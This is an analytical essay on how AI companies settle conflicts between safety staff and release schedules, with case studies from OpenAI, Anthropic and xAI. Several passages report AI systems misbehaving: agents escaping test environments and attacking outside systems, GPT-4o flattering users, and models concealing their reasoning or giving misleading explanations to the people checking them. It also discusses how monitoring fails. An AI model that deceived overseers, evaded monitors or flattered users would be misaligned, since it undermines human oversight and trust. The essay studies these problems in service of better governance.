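By several accounts, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, reports that one director, Natasha McCauley, found out when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

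In India, the reviewers never had the chance to raise a safety objection, so nobody overruled one. A compulsory review works only if the people who want to launch bring the model to the reviewers, and here a partner company already had the model. The accounts differ on how serious the lapse was. The New Yorker describes the release of an early version of ChatGPT, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a test of GPT-4. The missing approval is fairly well established, because both accounts report it and Hilton spoke under his own name.

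The directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Shivon Zilis, also a former director, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with them (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). That would have left them little chance to stop the release. Zilis was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and she works for one of his companies and has four children with him.

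#### Did a later model need a review?

The same lawsuit produced sworn evidence about a second model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the joint board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's.

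Murati said this under oath, but that does not prove Altman lied. Her evidence is that two colleagues gave her different accounts, which could also happen if Altman had misunderstood his lawyers. It is unclear from reports of her testimony whether the joint board eventually reviewed the model.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. This is probably the model Murati was asked about. A lawyer's contention is not evidence, however. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom Musk's side was paying, to assume that the contention was true. Schizer replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

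The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so we cannot infer from the verdict whom the jurors believed about the review. Murati now runs a competing company, which is a reason for some caution. But she did not want Altman dismissed in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify their decision, so she was not simply his opponent.

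The dispute was about who could decide that a review was unnecessary. Reviewers have much less power over releases if the legal department can exempt a model, or if the chief executive can say that the department has done so. OpenAI has since partly addressed this problem by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide unclear cases.

#### The directors' last resort

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Employees and investors backed him, and he returned within days. McCauley, one of the directors, resigned. She later testified that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that OpenAI's structure had depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed.

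OpenAI's directors had the highest formal authority in the company but lost their fight to remove Altman as chief executive. Their complaint was about his candour in general, and no particular release depended on the outcome. Staff who fought to keep him might have accepted a two-month delay to one model. The directors can now order such a delay through their safety committee, without having to dismiss anyone.

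### A promise of computing power

Safety staff also lost an argument about resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the real share was between 1% and 2%. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. Some researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

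Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. In a statement reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they did not yet know when future models would reach the company's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

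They responded to a complaint about resources by making a promise about release dates. Both sides could have been sincere. A chief executive can be willing to delay an unsafe model next year and still give this year's computers to the product department. But without the safety research, the company may have less evidence then that the model is unsafe.

Murati took a different side in each dispute. She told a safety researcher to give up on the computing power he had been promised, but she questioned an exemption from a safety review. The department she belonged to doesn't explain both choices. Supporting the researcher would have immediately taken scarce computers away from her, while questioning the exemption only required asking the general counsel about it.

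### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

In OpenAI's account, the evidence before release pointed in two directions:

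1. Automated tests of the update looked good, although none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery.
2. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users seemed to like it.
3. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about changes in tone and style, and did not explicitly flag flattery as the problem.

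OpenAI chose to launch an update that had good metrics, despite a few people's negative impressions of it. The company later concluded that "this was the wrong call".

The user trial was poor evidence about this fault because people often enjoy flattery, so the flattery that made the model worse could also improve its results. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The testers could not quantify or name the fault, and they lost the argument, as engineers at Thiokol with a similar difficulty had in 1986.

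This is some of the best evidence in any of the cases, because OpenAI was admitting its own mistake and had little reason to invent the testers' unease. But OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not say who decided. Its Preparedness Framework does not cover flattery, so the Safety Advisory Group probably had no formal role.

OpenAI overruled the testers but then changed its rules, promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. The promise would help a tester who had only a bad feeling about Heron. It was relatively easy for OpenAI to make, however, because restoring the previous version took about a day, though doing so would not undo a cyberattack.

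### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The clearest report of executives putting a release date ahead of a safety objection is a New York Times article republished by DT Next. Months before the July 2026 break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

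The New York Times saw messages setting out the employees' concerns, so the warning is well supported. It is less clear whether its reporters read the executives' replies or heard about them from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's published response did not address the emails directly. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

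Staff misread signs in May and June, which supports the substance of the warning. Better monitoring might have helped them, but it would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, because someone still had to recognise an alert as serious and stop the test.

The report does not name the executives who answered the emails. Employees told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, the head of security helped set the company's level of caution, and the dispute was not simply between a cautious security department and a hasty product department.

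In July, researchers from the company Hacktron showed OpenAI that they could break into its systems. Stuckey replied that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, which suggests that even a security chief can resent bad news. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The researchers could demonstrate the flaw, unlike the two employees, who could only warn that OpenAI might fail to notice something.

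Because OpenAI had organised its rules around releases, a launch date could determine the outcome of a safety question months before any launch review. The Safety Advisory Group would have reviewed the finished model only after the dangerous part of the process was over.

#### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, against its own internal policies. He attributes this to a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them.

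Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If managers ignored the signs, someone made a decision and can be asked to defend it. If they missed them, the company had a problem with detection, which a veto for the safety department would not have fixed. The emails to executives are evidence that someone ignored a general warning about monitoring, but not that anyone ignored signs of this escape.

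According to Bonta, who is OpenAI's opponent in court, the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He complains that it refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The number is hard to interpret without those details, since it could include both trivial lapses and serious attacks.

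Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri objects that the state has singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He points to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published.

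Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, thought that OpenAI's security was especially bad but that its competitors' was not much better. However, the fact that other companies had the same problem does not show whether OpenAI's executives rejected a specific warning.

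### Two decisions to hold back

OpenAI made the first of two decisions in favour of caution soon after the break-in. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, which its Preparedness Framework required. It would also pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

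After the break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept some larger training runs for Astra's successors on hold. On 28 August it restarted its large reinforcement learning run, saying that the new safety requirements were in place. Four days later it announced that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level, and two days after that it began to release the model.

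Fewer than four weeks passed between the first announcement and the release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not published a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. OpenAI could have lost a month of sales, or almost none if Astra would not have been ready sooner.

In return, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks when testers used known tricks, up from 59% for its predecessor. Other filters come after the model's own refusals, so the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is not the overall failure rate, but somebody still had to accept the remaining risk.

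In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The New York Times attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on restraint and honesty. This is the closest case in the public record to a safety objection stopping a release outright.

The objection came at a favourable time. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A review had also found earlier, unnoticed cases, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models. Its executives were due to meet President Trump and the Speaker of the House the next day. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have embarrassed even a company that cared only about sales. The product department may have agreed with the researchers,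 in which case neither side prevailed over the other.

#### Which body decided?

No public source shows which body made either decision. OpenAI's statement on Astra uses "we", and Axios attributes the August decision to the company. Jain explained the September decision but may not have made it. Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive would normally decide after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, but the directors' committee could have ordered a halt in either case.

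A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. If that is accurate, OpenAI did not make the August decision on government orders.

OpenAI has published pages about Astra's test results but has not said who approved the release, which makes it hard to learn from the decision. If Altman accepted the advisory group's recommendation over the product department's objections, that would be good evidence for an advisory system with a receptive chief executive. If the directors overruled Altman, it would be evidence for giving a veto to people outside management. If everyone agreed quickly, the formal arrangements may have made no difference.

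### Changing the rule

A company can also settle a conflict between safety and speed by changing the rule before a dispute arises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. No particular launch was publicly at stake, but a safety officer who wanted to stop a future model could no longer cite that commitment.

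Anthropic gave three main reasons when it announced the new policy:

- The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
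- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards required for more dangerous models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

It also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This is the strongest part of its case, but it depends on how competitors respond. Suppose Heron's developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year and its rivals have a 3% chance. Pausing would remove the 1%, but the rivals might win Heron's customers and speed up. The pause would still lower the total risk if their chance rose to 3.5%, but would increase it if their chance rose to 4.5%. Nobody has good measurements of this effect, and a company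 that would lose money by pausing has a reason to overestimate it.

Outside reviewers counted the change among the retreats from earlier pledges at four leading developers. Anthropic's own account of the old policy supports the case against the change. Anthropic had meant the policy to force it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching, and it reports that this worked. To comply, it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the stricter standard into effect in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. So the policy worked while following it cost little, and Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment before compliance became expensive, which is when a promise to pause is mainly useful.

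Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress in public, as a substitute for a binding requirement to pause. It describes these as goals and not "hard commitments". An executive who misses one may be embarrassed, but would not have to choose between pausing and openly breaking a requirement.

Anthropic considered keeping the promise on paper by defining the later standards so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. That counts in its favour, because an open retreat at least lets critics see what has changed. Its rules require the board to approve such changes, but it has not published the board's discussion, so nobody outside the company knows whether a director or safety manager argued for keeping the promise.

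Six months later, OpenAI cited its own written rule when it slowed Astra. OpenAI may have wanted to slow down anyway after the embarrassment at Hugging Face, but a manager who asks for a delay has a stronger case if the company has already promised one.

### Three dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who responded with an open letter on 8 October. The dispute was not about a release, but it bears on whether staff will speak up about the next one, because people who object to a decision need to be reasonably sure they won't lose their jobs for it.

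OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

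Balesni was working on the same problem with other companies. He wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Wang said, according to Financial Express, that OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's inbox. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that she told the executive immediately when she opened a sensitive email by mistake.

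OpenAI's research leaders stood by their finding that the three fired safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information, and wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no further details, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company generally keeps employment matters private, a normal policy that may also protect the researchers but prevents outsiders from checking the company's explanation.

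The three may have broken rules that OpenAI would have enforced against anyone, or the company may have used small lapses to remove critics. Both sides may also believe what they are saying. In their letter, the researchers call the investigation of the break-in unprecedented and say staff worked out internal policies as they went. Under those conditions, a researcher could see frank conversations with METR as part of the job while a manager saw them as leaks.

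According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said that their contacts with outsiders were "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If that is right, access to senior people did not protect them, but OpenAI maintains that they went beyond what those people had approved. Either way, other employees will find it hard to judge how much a board member's encouragement protects them.

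Korbak also wrote that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. A head of safety can be the person who enforces the company's decisions on safety staff, so it would be too simple to describe this as commercial departments silencing the safety department. A researcher who disagrees with that head needs someone else to turn to. The three wrote their open letter to the directors only after they had lost their jobs.

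CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI agreed with part of the researchers' letter, accepting that keeping advanced models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. The researchers had also asked the company not to use their dismissals as an excuse to back away from outside assessors, and in November it agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. Critics can influence policy after losing their jobs, though this is unlikely to reassure their former colleagues.

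### Models that nobody has released yet

Some disputes are still going on. In late November 2026, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most advanced internal models. Sources told Axios that some of these models seemed to conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfied the people checking them. Some researchers wanted to restrict access, and others questioned whether to continue training even more capable models before better safety methods exist.

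This evidence is weaker than sworn testimony or a company's admission because it comes from unnamed people through two news outlets. It doesn't identify the models, the executives on the other side or any planned release date. The employees may be describing an ordinary research debate, which both companies say they encourage. It is too early to count this as either a defeat or a victory for safety staff.

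These doubts arise early enough that a company can still change the training or build a better monitor, and it hasn't yet promised customers anything. But the people with doubts may have no formal decision to object to. Heron's head of safety can ask for six more weeks at a launch review, while a researcher who thinks that training should stop may only be able to send an email.

### How much the record can show

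The public record probably exaggerates how often safety staff lose. Suppose they win 70 of 100 disputes, and one in five defeats becomes public but only one in 50 victories does. Outsiders would hear of six defeats and one or two victories, so about four-fifths of the known cases would be defeats even though safety staff won most disputes. These figures are invented, and the true success rate could equally be 30%.

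The public record is also biased toward cases where safety objections prevailed, because companies like to announce their own restraint, especially after a scandal. OpenAI publicised both of its decisions to hold back but had no such reason to publicise the emails about monitoring. Zico Kolter's testimony that the directors' safety committee had formally asked for two delays is a useful exception, because he gave it in Musk's lawsuit and not in a company announcement.

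After the break-in, reporters searched for earlier warnings about monitoring, which creates the same hindsight problem found in accident inquiries. Judging whether the executives were reasonable would require knowing how many similar warnings they received and how often those turned out to be right.

Despite these problems, single cases can show what is possible. Microsoft ran a test without a review that was supposed to be compulsory. OpenAI released an update despite its testers' unease and later admitted that the testers had been right. It also held back a model that it had already built. These cases don't show how often such things happen, or whether a committee with a veto would have decided differently.

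Internal records would help, but people can dispute those too. Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI director, objected when OpenAI created its for-profit company. The New Yorker described notes from the time that indicate he voted against the plan, but the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining. Messages written during a dispute are often better evidence than minutes approved afterwards, and California's lawsuit may bring more of them into court.

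## Is safety authority stronger in one central team or spread across departments?

Neither arrangement is reliably stronger. Safety specialists who work inside a research or product department hear about plans early and can change them more easily, but the people they may have to oppose decide their pay. A central team is freer to object, but it often does so late and still needs computing power and engineers that other departments control. Under either arrangement, senior leadership can strengthen safety work or deprive it of resources, and the records of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic suggest that leadership's support matters more than where the specialists work.

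### One specialist under three arrangements

Suppose Heron's developer employs a specialist in cyberattacks. In September, six months before the planned release, researchers decide to train Heron on hacking exercises, which also make it better at finding bugs in ordinary software. The specialist thinks the hardest exercises will teach it to break into networks.

If she is embedded in the research department, she hears about the plan at a weekly meeting, when leaving out those exercises would still take only an afternoon. The head of research may agree. If he doesn't, the matter probably ends there, because he sets her tasks, rates her work and decides whether to promote her. She could go to the head of safety, who would sympathise but could not protect her bonus.

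In a central team, the head of safety decides her pay, so she can object without risking her bonus, and the head of safety can take the objection to the committee. But she may not learn about the exercises until January, when she tests the finished model. By then, removing the skill would mean repeating two months of training, so the head of research has much more reason to resist.

In a mixed arrangement, she has two managers. She sits with the researchers, who direct her daily work, but the head of safety decides her pay and promotion. If the head of research rejects her proposal in September, she can escalate it that week. The table shows a typical version of each arrangement, though companies vary.

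| | Central team | Embedded staff | Mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets her work | Head of safety | Host department | Host department, within duties agreed with the head of safety |
| Who decides pay and promotion | Head of safety | Host department | Head of safety, after asking the host |
| Where she gets computing power | A safety budget, or a request to research | The host's supply | Either, depending on the agreement |
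| When she learns of a plan | Often at a review | While colleagues are making it | While colleagues are making it |
| What happens if she objects | Head of safety takes it to the committee | The host's head can end the matter | She can take it to the head of safety |

A rough calculation shows why the choice is close. Suppose a specialist embedded in a department notices 80% of serious problems but raises only half of those, because her manager dislikes hearing about them. A specialist on the central team notices 50% and raises 90% of those. The embedded specialist then raises 40% of all serious problems and the central one 45%. If the embedded specialist raised 57% of what she noticed, she would do slightly better than the central one. Under a mixed arrangement in which she noticed 80% and raised three-quarters of those, she would raise 60% of all serious problems.

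These figures are invented, and the last one depends on whether the second reporting line is independent in practice. If the head of safety bases the employee's pay mainly on the researchers' ratings, the employee again depends on the researchers. Each manager may also assume that the other is checking the employee's work. The employee can also end up with two full-time workloads just before a launch, when both managers need her most.

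### Early influence and independence

An embedded specialist not only hears about plans early but also knows the product. If she has watched people use Heron, she can design a filter that stops attacks without blocking much of customers' ordinary work, and the engineers are more likely to keep it. Researchers who help her fix a danger may also come to see it as their problem. When safety belongs to another department, they can hand over a model and wait for someone else to find its flaws.

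TNW makes a similar case in its article on OpenAI's Preparedness team. A central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and its members may assess models they don't know well. Many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason.

A specialist placed in a research department may gradually come to think like her colleagues there. Managers tend to overlook problems outside their own department's experience, and some of Boeing's certifying engineers felt pressure from the company that paid them. Another department can take over the specialist's pay and appraisals, but after three years with the same researchers, she may still give them the benefit of the doubt.

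A central team can also add up risks that look small separately. Suppose the company allows each of five products a 0.5% chance per year of causing a severe incident, and each department honestly estimates its own product's chance at 0.4%, which is within the limit. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Someone has to ask whether the company is willing to accept that combined risk, and no single department is responsible for doing so.

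Risks can also combine. The research department improves Heron's hacking, and the product department lets Heron act inside customers' networks. Each change might be tolerable alone, but together they give a model that is good at hacking access to thousands of networks. Specialists embedded in the two departments could each approve their own department's change without seeing the combined risk.

A small central team could get this overall view by collecting estimates from specialists embedded in the departments and looking for combinations, as long as the departments can't edit the estimates first.

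### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team was, on paper, an unusually strong central team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, and it had its own staff and research subject. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing power, but by the team's account most of that never arrived. The team could not force OpenAI to provide the rest, so its larger experiments depended on executives who also had products to run.

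The wording of the promise was a weakness too. OpenAI offered a share of the computing power it had already secured, so the amount was fixed. If the company's supply then tripled, it could keep the promise and still leave the team with less than 7% of the new total. A team that studies ever larger models would fall behind.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved their team that month and moved its remaining members into broader research work, according to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Supporters of embedding recommend spreading safety researchers among the people who train models. But Leike had complained about the company's priorities and his team's shortage of computing power, and reassigning researchers does not fix either problem.

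The episode is a poor test of central teams in general. Sutskever, as a director, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, so his influence would probably have fallen after Altman returned, wherever his team sat in the company. Still, the team did not get the computing power, even with a co-founder's leadership and a published commitment.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about the Preparedness team, in part over what counts as a team. The newspaper reported that OpenAI closed it at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI presented the change as streamlining, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

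OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and nobody appears to have lost a job. A spokesperson told TNW and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams are responsible for particular risks, but that fits two different arrangements. OpenAI still has a central arrangement, with a separate leader for each subject, if those teams belong to Jain's safety organisation, but it has something closer to a mixed one if they belong to the departments that build the models. TNW assumes the second and places the decisions with people inside the teams that ship the product. OpenAI's statement does not rule this out, because a specialist can work in a product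 team and still report to Jain. It would help to know who decides the specialists' pay and whether anyone combines their findings into one estimate.

The independence of Jain's specialists also depends on who manages her. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. If Jain reports to that executive, her specialists are independent of the research leaders only below the executive's level, and the executive could settle a dispute between research and safety before the Safety Advisory Group heard about it. That might produce a quick and well-informed compromise, or it might suppress the objection.

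OpenAI announced its concern about Astra's skill at cyberattacks roughly a week after the reported closure. This is slight evidence that a separate team isn't necessary to raise such a concern, but the old team may have done much of the work behind the finding, since so little time had passed. The next few models will be a better test of the new arrangement.

Repeated reorganisation also does harm, whatever its purpose. The Adnkronos article *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists three other teams that OpenAI had dissolved since 2024: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness and moved to work on self-improving AI about five months later, which gave him hardly enough time to learn which managers would take a warning seriously.

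#### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and resigned from the company in October 2026, doubts that changing rules is enough. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the industry needed to look past "specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, according to the People Matters article *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

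He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Tom's Hardware reports in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* that he thought he should have stayed and fought for this change but found it nearly impossible at the company's pace.

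OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it is still strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson's remedy also takes more structure and money than the word "culture" suggests, because layers of protection need staff, time and people with the authority to stop work. At Heron's developer, the two layers might be an embedded specialist who reviews the training plan and a central team that tests the result without relying on her conclusions. The company would have to pay for both and launch later.

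### "Everyone's job" at xAI

Elon Musk has defended having no separate safety department. In February 2026, after reports that the safety organisation at his AI company, xAI, had collapsed, he replied that "everyone's job is safety". He said such departments have no power and exist to calm outsiders, and claimed that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest car and the safest rocket without one.

The case for spreading safety authority across departments is partly right. A safety department without computing power or access to decisions can make a company look more careful than it is, and the Superalignment team came close to this. Shared responsibility can also work when a failure is obvious and expensive for the people who caused it, as when a rocket explodes.

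SpaceX's record is less encouraging on harms that are easier to miss. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries to SpaceX workers, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains staff extensively. The harm done when a chatbot helps a stranger hurt someone is more like those injuries than like a rocket explosion, because the company may never hear about it. Cars and rockets must also meet government safety rules, while most chatbots face no comparable check before release.

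In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, Hayden Field (2026) of The Verge reports two former xAI employees' accounts of what the approach meant in practice. One said the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review beyond basic filters for content such as child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. He also said people made many release decisions in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company.

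The second said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no person reviewed them. "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," he told Field. Any employee can object in a group chat, but they have to do it in front of the owner, with no manager whose job is to back them up.

Both men were anonymous, and people who have left a company often think badly of it. But they agree on the main point, and Musk's own reorganisation fits their description. *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (Bloomberg, 2026) lists the company's four divisions, all organised around products, and quotes Musk telling staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

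An earlier arrangement at xAI may not have worked well either. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led both research and safety until he left in February 2026. In June, a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX for retaliation. Kim alleges that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safety measures he proposed and abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose article Claims Journal republished.

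Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions, while Field's second source says that Musk himself saw safety as censorship. Musk may have changed his mind, or one of the two sources may be wrong about him. If Kim is right, the chief executive's support for safety did little for an engineer whose immediate boss opposed it. A second reporting line would have given Kim someone else to go to before he lost his job.

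### Moving engineers towards safety

Central control can also help safety when the company's leaders hold it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That would be enough for a dozen projects the size of Heron's monitoring system, which needs twelve engineers. A central safety team could have asked the product department for those engineers, and an embedded specialist might have persuaded a few colleagues to help, but neither could have ordered the move.

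The number should be read cautiously because it is Anthropic's own figure and the three kinds of work are not equally relevant to severe harms. Better security makes a model harder to steal, but reliability mostly means that the service doesn't fail, which paying customers want anyway, so the product department may have supported the whole move. It is also hard to judge how much the company gave up without knowing which features it delayed and how long the engineers will stay.

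OpenAI promised a resource to its central Superalignment team and, by the team's account, mostly didn't deliver it, whereas Anthropic moved people who already had other jobs. Leaders made both decisions and can reverse a transfer as easily as they order one. A head of safety whose budget lasts beyond the next launch is less exposed when leaders change their minds.

### Do reporting lines matter more than being useful?

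Research inside banks suggests that specialists gain influence partly by making tools that decision-makers want to use. In *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two large British banks for five years. Earlier research had concentrated on specialists' formal positions and personal connections. Hall and his colleagues added "toolmaking", meaning how risk managers adopt, use and keep adjusting the tools that communicate their expertise to other managers. Risk managers compete for executives' limited attention with everyone else who presents figures to them.

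Heron's cyber specialist could apply this without changing who she reports to. She might write a one-page forecast of how much each extra week of work would lower the filter's failure rate. The head of product could use it to choose a launch date, and might start asking for it before he makes promises to customers. She would then influence the decision even though no written policy gave her a role in it.

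However, a risk manager's influence doesn't necessarily make a bank safer. Executives may value her because she finds the quickest way to get a deal approved. Two banks are also a small sample. In the larger studies of banks, those whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better during the financial crisis, so reporting lines may matter too. The two findings are compatible, because executives will often consult a useful risk manager but may stop when she tells them something they don't want to hear, which is when she needs a manager they don't control.

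Studies of responsible-AI staff, who try to prevent problems such as unfair or harmful products, show that employers largely determine what work counts as useful. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people doing this work in industry. Many said that their companies acted mainly in response to outside pressure and that performance reviews gave them little credit. If a company rewards only launches and user growth, its specialists will be considered useful when they help with those goals.

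*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found similar obstacles in interviews with technology workers responsible for ethics in product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their concerns were hard to express in the metrics their employers rewarded. They also took personal risks when they raised problems. These findings strengthen the case for independent control of these workers' pay.

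The studies of responsible-AI staff rely on the specialists' own accounts, and a product manager might have described the same meetings differently. Most of the harms these specialists dealt with were also less severe than a cyberattack, so executives may listen more readily to a specialist who warns of a disaster that could ruin the company.

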